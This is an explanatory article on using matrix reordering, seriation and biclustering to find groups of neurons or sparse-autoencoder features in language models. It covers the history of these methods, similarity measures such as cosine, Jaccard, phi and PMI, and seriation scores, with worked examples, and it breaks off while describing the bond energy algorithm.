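# Matrix reordering, seriation and biclustering for finding groups of features in neural networks

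## What reordering a similarity matrix can show

Matrix reordering means rearranging the rows and columns of a table so that similar items are next to each other, without changing the values. Archaeologists, sociologists, cartographers and biologists developed the main techniques over more than a century, often independently. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks now use these techniques, along with related methods for grouping items, to look for parts of a network that work together.

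### Neurons, features and groups

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, every layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with thousands of small computing units called neurons. For each word or word fragment in the input, a neuron produces one number, its activation. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons were the first parts of deep networks researchers tried to interpret, and that early work often matched them to recognisable concepts.

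Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to inputs with no obvious connection. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One proposed explanation, superposition, is that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. On this view, the units to look for are features, which are directions in the space of activations that represent properties of the input. A single neuron corresponds to a direction along one axis of that space.

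To find such directions, Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of activations at one moment, the SAE approximates it as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises the total amount of feature activity, so most of the $f_i$ are zero on any given input. The model in question had only 512 neurons in its MLP. The dictionaries ranged from 512 features to 131,072.

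Researchers now disagree about whether this detour through learned features is necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated that, when positive and negative activations are counted separately, roughly 90% of neurons in one language model have one main job. A month later Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reported that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. On the other side, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model must keep on each word fragment to leave its predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need a smaller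 share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

Groups matter whichever side is right, because a dictionary of 131,072 features is too long to read one entry at a time, and even a perfectly clean neuron may do only part of a job. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes six neurons, in six different layers of Llama-3.1-8B, that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Removing any one of them does almost no damage, so someone who tested neurons one at a time would conclude that none of the six mattered. Removing all six changes the model's predictions a great deal, with a median Kullback–Leibler divergence of 4.99 (zero means no change). When the researchers kept those six, plus four neurons that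 are active on almost everything, and switched off the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in the same layers, the median was only 0.053.

The methods for finding groups work the same way on neurons, learned features, whole layers and attention heads (the components that carry information from one word to another). "Unit" here means whichever of these a researcher wants to group.

### One matrix, two pictures

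A similarity matrix is a square table with one row and one column for each unit. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ measures how similar units $i$ and $j$ are, for example by how often both are active on the same inputs. A heat map shows the table with shades instead of numbers, and here bright means similar. An ordering is the sequence in which the units are listed, and it is the same for rows and columns.

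Suppose an SAE has found three features that respond to legal writing (L1, L2, L3) and three that respond to recipes (R1, R2, R3). Two features from the same topic have a similarity of 0.8, two from different topics have 0.1, and every feature has a similarity of 1 to itself. If the features happen to alternate in the list, the matrix looks like this:

| | L1 | R1 | L2 | R2 | L3 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
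| **L1** | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| **R1** | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| **L2** | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| **R2** | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| **L3** | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| **R3** | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 |

Now move the legal features to the front:

| | L1 | L2 | L3 | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L1** | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
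| **L2** | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **L3** | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **R1** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **R2** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| **R3** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

In a heat map, the second table has two bright squares on the diagonal. Each square is a block, a set of units that are more similar to one another than to the rest. Both tables contain the same values; the similarity of L1 to L2, for example, is 0.8 in both. The first table therefore contains the same blocks, but the eye can't pick them out because their members are not next to each other.

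Six features have 6! = 720 possible orders. To keep each group together, one can put either topic first (2 ways), then arrange the legal features (3! = 6 ways) and the recipe features (6 ways) in any order, which makes 2 × 6 × 6 = 72. A random order therefore shows both blocks one time in ten. The odds fall quickly as the matrix grows. With two groups of ten, a random order keeps each group together about once in 92,000 tries, and Liiv (2008), in *Pattern Discovery Using Seriation and Matrix Reordering*, puts the number of orders for a hundred items at about $9 \times 10^{157}$. That is too many to check, so a computer needs a score to guide its search. A simple score is the sum of the similarities between neighbours in the list. The alternating order scores 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the grouped order scores 4 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 3.3.

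All 72 good orders produce the same picture and the same score. L1's position next to L2 rather than L3 is therefore arbitrary, although a reader of the heat map could easily think it meant something. Real data rarely contain exact ties but often contain near ties, which different scores break differently. Liiv arranges a small example of eight items by hand and with two different algorithms, and gets three orders that each show something different. There is no agreed standard for deciding which of them is right.

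### Blocks, bands and hubs

Bright areas near the diagonal can come from arrangements other than groups. For example, six features might respond to successive temperatures from freezing to boiling, with similarity falling by 0.2 at each step. Neighbours then have a similarity of 0.8, features two steps apart 0.6, and the two ends 0. The heat map shows a band, a bright stripe along the diagonal that fades steadily towards the corners. The order of the features carries information, but the band has no boundaries because every pair of neighbours is equally similar. In the legal and recipe example, by contrast, the similarity between neighbours drops from 0.8 to 0.1 at exactly one place.

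A hub is a single unit that is similar to all the others. For example, one feature might have a similarity of 0.8 to each of five features that barely resemble one another. Its row and column form a bright cross, which reordering can move but not remove. In any position, the hub forms a small bright square with its neighbour that looks like a group of two. Any of the other four features would form the same square if it were next to the hub.

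Hubs are a practical problem in language models. Shilov and colleagues recorded, for each of ten million prompts, the five neurons in each layer with the most influence on the model's prediction, and then counted how often two neurons appeared together. Raw counts would have favoured neurons that appear often, so the researchers scored each pair by how far its count exceeded what would be expected from how often each neuron appeared. They also labelled neurons "always on" if they were among the most influential for more than 20% of prompts, and removed 17 of these from the groups they found. The four extra neurons in the "an" experiment were of this kind. Hubs removed from the groups can still matter to the network, and the researchers kept them switched on when they tested whether a group was sufficient by itself.

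### Ordering, partitioning and biclustering

"Clustering a heat map" can mean any of three tasks, each of which produces a different kind of result.

Ordering, or seriation, gives every unit a position in a line but doesn't mark where one group ends and the next begins. In the six-feature example the boundary is obvious, but the person looking at the picture still has to supply it. With real data, finding the boundaries can be hard. *Identifying clusters in Czekanowski's diagram* (2024) discusses seriation software for the shaded diagrams of the anthropologist Jan Czekanowski. It notes that these diagrams usually show clear groupings but that it is not straightforward to say where each one ends, and it adds a separate procedure for finding the borders.

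Partitioning assigns every unit to exactly one group. It doesn't order the units, so all 72 good orders of the six features correspond to the same partition. A partition also loses information that an ordering keeps, such as which groups resemble each other and which units sit between two groups. A partitioning method that has to return two groups would cut the temperature band somewhere, and the output would look just like the output for two real blocks. A heat map of the partitioned matrix is one way to catch this, since it would show the similarities across the cut.

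The two tasks are often done together. A common method builds a tree by repeatedly merging the most similar units, then lists the leaves of the tree from left to right. Liiv points out that the order at each fork is arbitrary unless a further step sets it, so part of what appears in the picture comes from the software. Groups can also be found without a picture. Shilov and colleagues treated their pair scores as a network of links between neurons and partitioned that network directly, at six levels of fineness.

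Biclustering looks for a set of rows and a set of columns on which those rows behave alike. It normally starts from a rectangular table, for instance with features as rows and inputs as columns. The statistician John Hartigan described an early version in 1972. Biclustering can find features that agree on only some inputs. For example, two features might rise and fall together on contracts but be unrelated on all other text. Averaging over all inputs hides this connection by making their similarity low, and reordering the similarity matrix cannot recover it. Knaus and Karic (2025), in *Reorderable Matrices*, note that biclustering finds local patterns but may miss the overall trend.

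### From Egyptian graves to heat maps

The oldest of these methods was used to put graves in chronological order. In the 1890s the Egyptologist Flinders Petrie excavated prehistoric cemeteries whose graves held a lot of pottery but nothing that gave a date. According to World Archaeology's *Petrie at Naqada*, Petrie chose 900 graves from three sites, about a quarter of the total, to study. He listed the contents of each on a strip of cardboard and moved the strips around until graves with similar pots lay close together. His 1899 paper arranged the pottery in seven successive stages. Liiv later turned Petrie's chart into a seven-by-seven table that shows a pure band, because each stage shares two types of pottery with the stage before it, two with the stage after it, and none with any other.

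Sources differ on how far Petrie's order came from the data alone. Liiv credits him with relying on similarity rather than a theory of how pottery develops, while Cambridge's Whipple Library says that Victorian ideas about progress from simple to complex forms influenced the arrangement. Petrie's notes no longer exist, so this may remain uncertain.

In 1909 Czekanowski compared skulls to sort out the varieties of Neanderthal. He calculated the average difference in measurements between each pair and shaded the resulting table in five patterns. Liiv considers this probably the first published work to reorder and shade a table of similarities. The method could also show where a disputed specimen belonged. Another scholar had used a Scythian warrior's skull to argue that Neanderthal traits survived into historical times, but Czekanowski's analysis placed it among the skulls of modern humans.

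In 1951, George Brainerd and W. S. Robinson proposed a precise definition of a good order for archaeological collections. The highest similarities should lie along the matrix's diagonal, and values should fall away from it, a pattern still named after Robinson. Robinson measured the similarity of two collections of potsherds by adding up the differences in their percentages of each type and subtracting the sum from 200. Two collections with identical proportions score 200, and two with no type in common score 0. *Robinson's Coefficient of Agreement* (1951) describes and criticizes Robinson's formula.

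Reordering appeared in sociology in 1946, when Elaine Forsyth and Leo Katz, apparently unaware of the earlier work, rearranged tables of who liked whom to put circles of friends together. From the 1960s, the French cartographer Jacques Bertin promoted the "reorderable matrix" as a tool for any kind of table. His team built physical versions from shaded plastic cells on rods, which a person could unlock and slide by hand. By Bertin's account, a matrix took three days to build and three weeks to process and interpret.

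Bertin's best-known example lists townships and the services each one has, such as a railway station or a high school. Knaus and Karic say the reordered table reveals clear blocks. Liiv says it shows how rural places turn into urban ones, which is a gradient. Both readings are reasonable, and the table alone is not enough to decide between them. Biologists later used reordered heat maps for much larger tables, with thousands of genes measured across hundreds of samples. A block in one of these heat maps suggests that its genes are active together. Most people now encounter the method in this form, which is also the closest in purpose to its use on neural networks.

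Archaeologists had good reason to expect a line, because time has only one dimension. But the line they found sometimes reflected something other than time. An ordering of Danish hoards by their daggers, axes and swords, which Stephen Shennan presented in 1997, runs from strongly male hoards to strongly female ones. Interpretability researchers seldom have such a line in mind. They usually want to know which units belong together, which is a slightly different problem from finding the best sequence. The legal and recipe features, once grouped, satisfy Robinson's condition perfectly, but so do the temperature features, which have no groups.

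## Measuring similarity between neurons or features

Neurons or features can form a block in a heat map only if the chosen measure gives them high similarities to one another. Suppose one SAE feature fires on the word "plaintiff" and another on "defendant". Their similarity is close to zero if the measure counts how often both fire on the same word, but high if it counts how often both fire in the same document. Reordering a matrix built with the first measure would not reveal the block of legal features that is obvious with the second.

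Researchers mostly compare units by their directions, by when they are active, or by which predictions they influence, and a block in the matrix means something different in each case. Whole layers need other measures, such as centred kernel alignment, which compares how two layers arrange the same inputs.

### Directions

In an SAE, the direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ of feature $i$ is its decoder vector. The usual way to compare two directions is cosine similarity:

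$$\cos(i,j) = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j}{\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{d}_j \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between two SAE features' decoder directions is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Calculating it requires only the SAE's weights, so it takes little compute and doesn't depend on a choice of text. A block in a cosine matrix is a set of features that push the network's activations in similar directions, though these features may never fire together.

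An SAE also has encoder weights, which determine when each feature fires. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) recommends using decoder weights to find redundant features, since encoder weights can look alike just because training keeps activity sparse. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out, however, that a decoder vector can have the right direction even when its encoder weights almost never make the feature fire. A pair with high cosine similarity may therefore include a feature that the SAE hardly uses.

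Training settings can also affect the measured similarity between features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes SAEs trained on artificial data with known true features, using different values of L0, the average number of features active on an input. When L0 was too high or too low, the decoder vectors became mixtures of several true features, which made them more similar to one another. The average absolute cosine between decoder vectors was lowest at the correct L0. Some of the brightness in a cosine matrix may therefore come from a badly chosen L0.

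Comparing features by decoder direction and by activity can give very different results. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Grouping features by how often they fired together produced 141 modules across 18 layers. The decoder vectors barely reflected these modules. The average cosine similarity between two features was 0.0007, and the average for pairs within a module differed from that for other pairs by only 0.075 standard deviations. But the modules were very broad, with 6 to 12 per layer covering nearly all the features, and a few thousand pairs with similar vectors would barely change an average over millions.

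Decoder cosine and activation similarity agree mainly on close pairs of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares features from two SAEs of different sizes, both trained on GPT-2. Among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the $R^2$ between the two measures was 0.87. Decoder cosine therefore seems reliable for finding near-duplicates, but much less reliable for finding features that share a topic.

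### Firing together

For units with continuous activity, such as most neurons, a common measure is the Pearson correlation. If $x_{ti}$ is the activation of unit $i$ at position $t$ in the text, and $\bar{x}_i$ is its average, then

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t (x_{ti}-\bar{x}_i)(x_{tj}-\bar{x}_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_{ti}-\bar{x}_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (x_{tj}-\bar{x}_j)^2}}$$

A block in a correlation matrix is a set of units whose activity rises and falls together. SAE features are zero most of the time, so researchers often record only whether each one fires, and count. Divide the text into $N$ windows. Let $n_i$ be the number of windows in which feature $i$ fires, $n_{ij}$ the number in which both $i$ and $j$ fire, and $n_{00}$ the number in which neither does. The table gives seven measures and their values for four pairs of features in 10,000 windows:

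- Pair A: each feature fires in 100 windows, and they fire together in 50.
- Pair B: each fires in 5,000, together in 2,500.
- Pair C: each fires in 100, together in 1.
- Pair D: each fires in 2, together in 1.

| Measure | Formula | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | $\frac{n_{ij}}{n_i+n_j-n_{ij}}$ | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.005 | 0.333 |
| Dice | $\frac{2n_{ij}}{n_i+n_j}$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
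| Overlap | $\frac{n_{ij}}{\min(n_i,\,n_j)}$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Simple matching | $\frac{n_{ij}+n_{00}}{N}$ | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.9998 |
| Phi | $\frac{N n_{ij}-n_i n_j}{\sqrt{n_i n_j (N-n_i)(N-n_j)}}$ | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Pointwise mutual information (PMI) | $\log_2 \frac{N n_{ij}}{n_i n_j}$ | 5.64 | 0 | 0 | 11.29 |
| z-score | $\frac{n_{ij}-n_i n_j/N}{\sigma_{ij}}$ | 49.5 | 0 | 0 | 50.0 |

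Pairs A and B have the same Jaccard similarity, although only the features in A are related. Each feature in B fires in half of the windows, so by chance the two would fire together in a quarter of them, or 2,500, which is exactly the number observed. The features in A would share only one window by chance, but they share 50. A group of frequent but unrelated features can therefore form a bright block in a Jaccard matrix.

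Phi, PMI and the z-score correct for this by comparing the count with the expected number, $n_i n_j/N$. Phi is the Pearson correlation applied to zeros and ones. PMI is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the actual and expected counts, so a value of 5.64 means the pair fires together 50 times as often as expected by chance.

Simple matching fails in the opposite way. The features in C are unrelated, yet they score 0.98 because neither fires in 9,801 of the windows. Since almost all SAE features fire rarely, nearly every pair would score close to 1 and the whole heat map would be bright.

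Similarity scores based on small counts can be misleading. Pair D matches or beats pair A on every measure in the table, although its features have fired together only once. Two unrelated features that each fire twice have a probability of about 0.0004 of firing together at least once. But 10,000 such features form about 50 million pairs, so roughly 20,000 pairs would do so by chance. The simplest protection is to require a minimum number of joint firings. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) warns that correlations based on fewer than about ten joint firings may be spurious.

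The z-score divides the excess over chance by $\sigma_{ij}$, the amount by which the count would typically vary if each feature's firings fell in random windows. On that assumption

$$\sigma_{ij}^2 = \frac{n_i n_j (N-n_i)(N-n_j)}{N^2(N-1)}$$

and $z$ equals phi times $\sqrt{N-1}$. For a fixed amount of text, then, phi and this z-score rank all pairs identically. More text raises the z-score of a real association but leaves phi about the same. With ten million windows, a z-score of 8 corresponds to a phi of only 0.0025. A large z-score is good evidence that an association exists, and says little about how strong it is.

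Dice and Jaccard rank pairs identically, since Dice equals $2J/(1+J)$, where $J$ is the Jaccard similarity. A method that adds up similarities can still give different groups depending on which measure it uses.

Overlap is useful when one feature is a special case of another. If a narrow feature fires in 20 windows, all among the 1,000 where a broader feature fires, overlap is 1, Jaccard is 0.02 and phi is 0.13. But overlap also turns frequent features into hubs. A feature that fires in 9,000 of the 10,000 windows would have an overlap of about 0.9 with every unrelated rare feature.

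Overlap is symmetric, so it also doesn't show which of two features contains the other. Balcells and colleagues kept this information by using two one-way measures between features in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small. Sufficiency is how often the later feature fires when the earlier one does, and necessity is how often the earlier feature fires when the later one does. For example, a layer-2 feature for Estonia almost never fired unless two layer-1 features did, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones.

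### Windows, thresholds and frequent features

Which features count as active together depends on the size of the window. Counting over single tokens (words or word fragments) finds features that respond to the same piece of text, while counting over documents finds features that share a subject. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) compared five of these measures and used blocks of 256 tokens.

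Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, computed Jaccard similarities between the same features at four window sizes in one biology textbook (sentence, paragraph, subchapter and chapter). They recorded which features fired in each sentence, then counted a feature as present in a larger window if it fired in at least one sentence there.

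Longer windows make every feature look more frequent. A feature that fires on each token independently with 1% probability would appear in about 92% of 256-token windows. Two unrelated features like this have a Jaccard similarity of 0.005 when counted by token and 0.86 by window. Real firings tend to come in bursts, so the effect is usually smaller, but a Jaccard matrix computed over long windows can have high values for this reason alone.

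Researchers must also choose the activation above which a feature counts as firing. Li and colleagues used a threshold of 1 for every feature. This is simple, but features have different scales, and one whose activation never exceeds 1 would disappear from the matrix. Winnicki and colleagues gave each feature its own threshold. Kendiukhov counted the 32 strongest features at each position, which were the only ones the SAE allowed to be active. A high threshold keeps the clearest cases but leaves fewer joint firings to count, which makes accidents like pair D more common.

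Correcting for frequency doesn't remove every problem with frequent features. If legal text has an unusual number of semicolons, a semicolon feature will fire with many legal features more often than chance predicts, so using phi will still put it in the legal block. Winnicki and colleagues dealt with such features before building any matrix by comparing activity on the biology textbook with activity on world history and geology textbooks, then checking whether each remaining feature stood for a visible and distinctive biological concept. This makes the blocks easier to read, but the researchers' idea of the subject then partly determines which blocks can appear.

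The SAE limits which features can fire together. Clarke's *SAE Latent Co-occurrence* found clusters of features in GPT-2 small that fired together, and these became smaller and rarer as the SAE's dictionary grew. Two properties might also occur together so consistently that the SAE learns only one feature for both. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) models activations as sums of a few hidden features. If two of those features always had the same strength, only the sum of their directions would appear in the data, and an SAE could not separate them. The matrix would then have a single row where it could have had its tightest block.

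### Influence on the same prediction

A unit can be very active without affecting what the network does next. To measure influence, Shilov and colleagues looked at the last position of each prompt and gave each neuron the score

$$a = \left| h \, \frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y})}{\partial h} \right|$$

where $h$ is the neuron's activation and $p(\hat{y})$ is the probability of the model's preferred next token. The derivative measures how sensitive that probability is to a small change in the neuron. Multiplying by $h$ gives a rough estimate of the effect of switching the neuron off. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a derivative of 0.1 scores 0.2, while a neuron with an activation of 50 and a derivative of 0 scores nothing.

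Joint influence was then counted the same way as joint firing. A block is a set of neurons that tend to influence the same predictions. These neurons don't have to affect one another. Because the score is an absolute value, some may have a positive effect on the predicted token and others a negative one.

Decoder cosine is a poor substitute for measuring influence, at least between layers. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, looked for cases in which two features jointly predict a third. One feature, $s$, is active in the stream of information entering a layer. Another, $u$, is part of what the layer's MLP adds, and the third, $t$, is active in the result. Their score was

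$$\frac{E[t \mid s,u]-E[t \mid s]-E[t \mid u]+E[t]}{\text{standard deviation of } t}$$

where $E[t \mid s,u]$ is the average activation of $t$ when both $s$ and $u$ are active, and a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The score is high when the combination predicts more of $t$ than the two features' separate contributions would.

The researchers then removed $u$ and measured the change in $t$. In the small model Pythia-160M, 38,125 of 262,735 triples showed a strong effect, meaning a change of at least two standard deviations. In 88.0% of these strong cases, both $s$ and $u$ had a decoder cosine below 0.7 with $t$. Among triples in which $u$ and $t$ had a cosine of at least 0.7, 70.2% showed a strong effect, compared with 14.5% overall. In Gemma-3-4B, both cosines were below 0.7 in 53.6% of strong cases, but the researchers tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples.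 A high cosine is therefore decent evidence of influence, but a low cosine does little to rule it out.

Firing together is also an imperfect guide. When Balcells and colleagues switched off features in one layer and measured the effect on features in the next, the size of the effect was only weakly related to the Pearson correlation between their activations. A matrix of pairwise comparisons also can't represent joint effects like those Droste and colleagues measured.

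### Similar patterns of words

Features can also be similar in the text around their firings, even if they never fire together. In *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) compared 2,048 features from one SAE on GPT-2 small. They ran the model on about 79,000 tokens of artificial text, including code, web addresses, emails and passages in several languages. They then represented each feature as a graph whose points were the 30 tokens that appeared most often near its strong activations, and linked two tokens if they appeared near each other at least three times.

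To compare two graphs, the researchers gave each token a number for how often it occurred with the others. They then averaged each token's number with those of its neighbours, in three rounds. The similarity of two features was, in effect, the cosine between the histograms of the numbers in their graphs. This measure depends on how the tokens connect, not on which tokens they are, so a block contains features whose graphs have a similar structure.

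The researchers divided the features into ten clusters and labelled each feature by its most common kind of token, such as symbols or letters. They then measured purity, the share of features that match the most common label in their cluster. The graphs produced one cluster in which alphabetic features were the most common, with a purity of 0.516. Decoder cosine produced no such cluster, so the paper reports its alphabetic purity as 0.000.

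This result is weaker evidence for the graphs than it sounds, because it rests on one cluster of 161 features, barely half of them alphabetic. Overall purity was 0.760 for the graphs and 0.754 for decoder cosine. The second figure appears to be the share of symbolic features, which is the purity one would get by putting every feature in a single cluster. Counting each feature's top tokens did better than both, with a purity of 0.854 overall and 0.749 for alphabetic clusters. This comparison somewhat favours the token counts, because the labels came from the same tokens.

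In this experiment, the clusters depended heavily on the choice of similarity measure. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues clustered the same features using different measures and compared the results with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for chance agreement. The graph clusters and the cosine clusters scored 0.002, so knowing a feature's group under one measure gave practically no information about its group under the other.

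### Negative values and weak links

Cosine, correlation, phi, PMI and z-scores can all be negative, but many clustering methods accept only nonnegative similarities. Replacing negative values with zero treats negatively related features as unrelated. Taking absolute values can put opposites in the same block, which may be reasonable for a "he" feature and a "she" feature if the aim is to find all pronoun features. Rescaling a correlation $r$ to $(1+r)/2$ keeps the order of the values but gives every uncorrelated pair a similarity of 0.5, and thousands of such pairs can outweigh a small block in a method that sums similarities.

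Negative association between rare features is hard to detect. Two features that each fire in 100 of 10,000 windows and never together have a phi of only −0.010, because only one joint firing is expected by chance. Their PMI is minus infinity. Two features that each fire in half of the windows and never together have a phi of −1.

Most pairs of features in a large dictionary are only weakly similar, and there are too many pairs to keep. Balcells and colleagues studied about 300,000 features, which gave around six billion pairs between adjacent layers. One solution is to keep only links above a fixed threshold. Shilov and colleagues required a count of at least 5 and a z-score of at least 8, which also removed all negative links. A fixed threshold can leave many units with no links.

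The alternative is to keep each unit's strongest few neighbours, as Winnicki and colleagues did. Then every unit has neighbours, including units that aren't really similar to anything. Requiring a link to be among the strongest for both units, rather than for only one, removes most of a hub's links, because many units may have the hub on their lists but the hub's own list is short.

The LessWrong post *preliminary results on building graphs from saes* applies the two-way rule to an SAE with about 131,000 features on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. For each feature, the method selects the most correlated features as candidates, then keeps those that still help predict the feature's activity after accounting for the other candidates. This removes links that exist only because two features both depend on a third. The resulting groups were mostly grammatical, such as one for possessive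 pronouns. Link strength was only weakly related to the cosine similarity of the features' decoder vectors.

Few links were dependable when the procedure was repeated on 30 random samples. About 205,000 links appeared at least once, but shuffled data produced about 196,000. The real data had 57,047 links that appeared at least twice, compared with 1,981 in shuffled data, but only 302 that appeared in all 30 samples.

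## Ordering by a score or by a cluster tree

Most ordering methods search the $n!$ possible orders of $n$ units for one with a good score. Others take the order from the leaves of a cluster tree. The choice matters for finding blocks because an order with the best possible score can still split a group in two.

### Robinson form and four scores

Most scores use dissimilarities, which are low for units that are alike. One way to get them is to subtract each similarity from 1. Here $d_{ij}$ is the dissimilarity between the units in positions $i$ and $j$.

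In Robinson form, the pattern that Brainerd and Robinson proposed, similarities never increase as one moves away from the diagonal along a row or column, and dissimilarities never decrease. For any three units in positions $i<k<j$, this means

$$d_{ik}\le d_{ij}\quad\text{and}\quad d_{kj}\le d_{ij}$$

The two outer units must differ from each other at least as much as either differs from the unit between them. Hahsler (2017), in *An Experimental Comparison of Seriation Methods For One-Mode Two-Way Data*, notes that most real data are very unlikely to have an order that meets this condition, so scores measure how close an order comes to meeting it. Lower is better for all four common scores below.

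| Score | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Robinson events | $\sum_{i<k<j} \left([d_{ik}>d_{ij}] + [d_{kj}>d_{ij}]\right)$ | Number of violations of the two conditions |
| Linear seriation | $-\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}\,(j-i)$ | How far apart dissimilar units are |
| 2-SUM | $\sum_{i<j} \frac{(j-i)^2}{1+d_{ij}}$ | How far apart similar units are, with large gaps counting most |
| Path length | $\sum_{i} d_{i,i+1}$ | Total dissimilarity between neighbours |

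A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Path length is the counterpart of the sum of neighbouring similarities used earlier for the legal and recipe features. It also takes by far the least computation. For 10,000 units, computing it means adding 9,999 numbers, while counting anti-Robinson events takes about 333 billion comparisons.

Hahsler ranked 100 random matrices by 15 scores and compared the rankings. The scores ranged from local to global, with path length at the local end, 2-SUM at the global end, and linear seriation and anti-Robinson events in between.

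### How a neighbour-only score can split a block

Suppose an SAE has four legal features (L1 to L4) and one feature each for Latin phrases, sums of money and medical reports. Any two legal features have a dissimilarity of 2. Latin has a dissimilarity of 5 to L1, as does money to L2 and L3, and medicine to L4. All other pairs have a dissimilarity of 9.

| | Latin | L1 | L2 | Money | L3 | L4 | Medicine |
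|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Latin** | 0 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| **L1** | 5 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| **L2** | 9 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| **Money** | 9 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| **L3** | 9 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| **L4** | 9 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| **Medicine** | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 0 |

The legal features are clearly a group, since they are closer to one another than to anything else. But the order in this table, which puts money in the middle of the group, has the shortest possible path:

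| Order | Path length | Anti-Robinson events | Linear seriation | 2-SUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin, L1, L2, Money, L3, L4, Medicine | 24 | 8 | −390 | 29.2 |
| Latin, Medicine, L4, L1, L2, L3, Money | 25 | 3 | −406 | 25.3 |

If the legal features stay together, the group has only two ends, so at most two of the other three features can be next to it. The third must be next to another non-legal feature, which adds 9 to the total. Putting money between L2 and L3 splits the group, but then every adjacent pair adds only 2 or 5. The other three scores compare all pairs, so they get worse when L1 and L2 are separated from L3 and L4. The second order does better on each of these scores than any order that splits the legal group.

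Climer and Zhang (2006), in *Rearrangement Clustering*, identified this flaw, which they say researchers had overlooked for three decades. In one of their examples, the shortest path through three clusters of points cuts the largest cluster in half, so that two points almost on top of each other have 16 others between them in the ordering. This happens because the long jumps between clusters dominate the path's total length, and splitting a cluster shortens them.

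This happens only when some jumps between groups are shorter than others. If all jumps between groups are equally long, and longer than any step within a group, the shortest path makes as few jumps as possible and every group stays whole. The legal and recipe features are an example of this.

### Searching for a good order

For very small matrices, a computer can try every order. The R package manual *Seriate Dissimilarity Matrices, Matrices or Arrays* puts the limit at about 12 units. Branch-and-bound methods, which discard groups of orders that cannot beat the best one found so far, can handle somewhat fewer than 50 units. Larger matrices usually need a heuristic, which finds a good order but doesn't guarantee the best one.

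One of the oldest methods is the bond energy algorithm, which McCormick, Schweitzer and White published in 1972 in *Problem Decomposition and Data Reorganization by a Clustering Technique*. It reorders a table with no negative values. The bond between two rows is the sum of the products of their entries, column by column. The algorithm places one row arbitrarily, then inserts each remaining row in turn where it adds most to the total bond between neighbours. It then does the same for the columns.

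In the legal and recipe matrix, the bond between two legal rows is 2.27, and the bond between a legal row and a recipe row is 0.52. If the list so far is L1, R1, putting L2 on either side of L1 adds 2.27 and putting it after R1 adds 0.52, so L2 goes next to L1.

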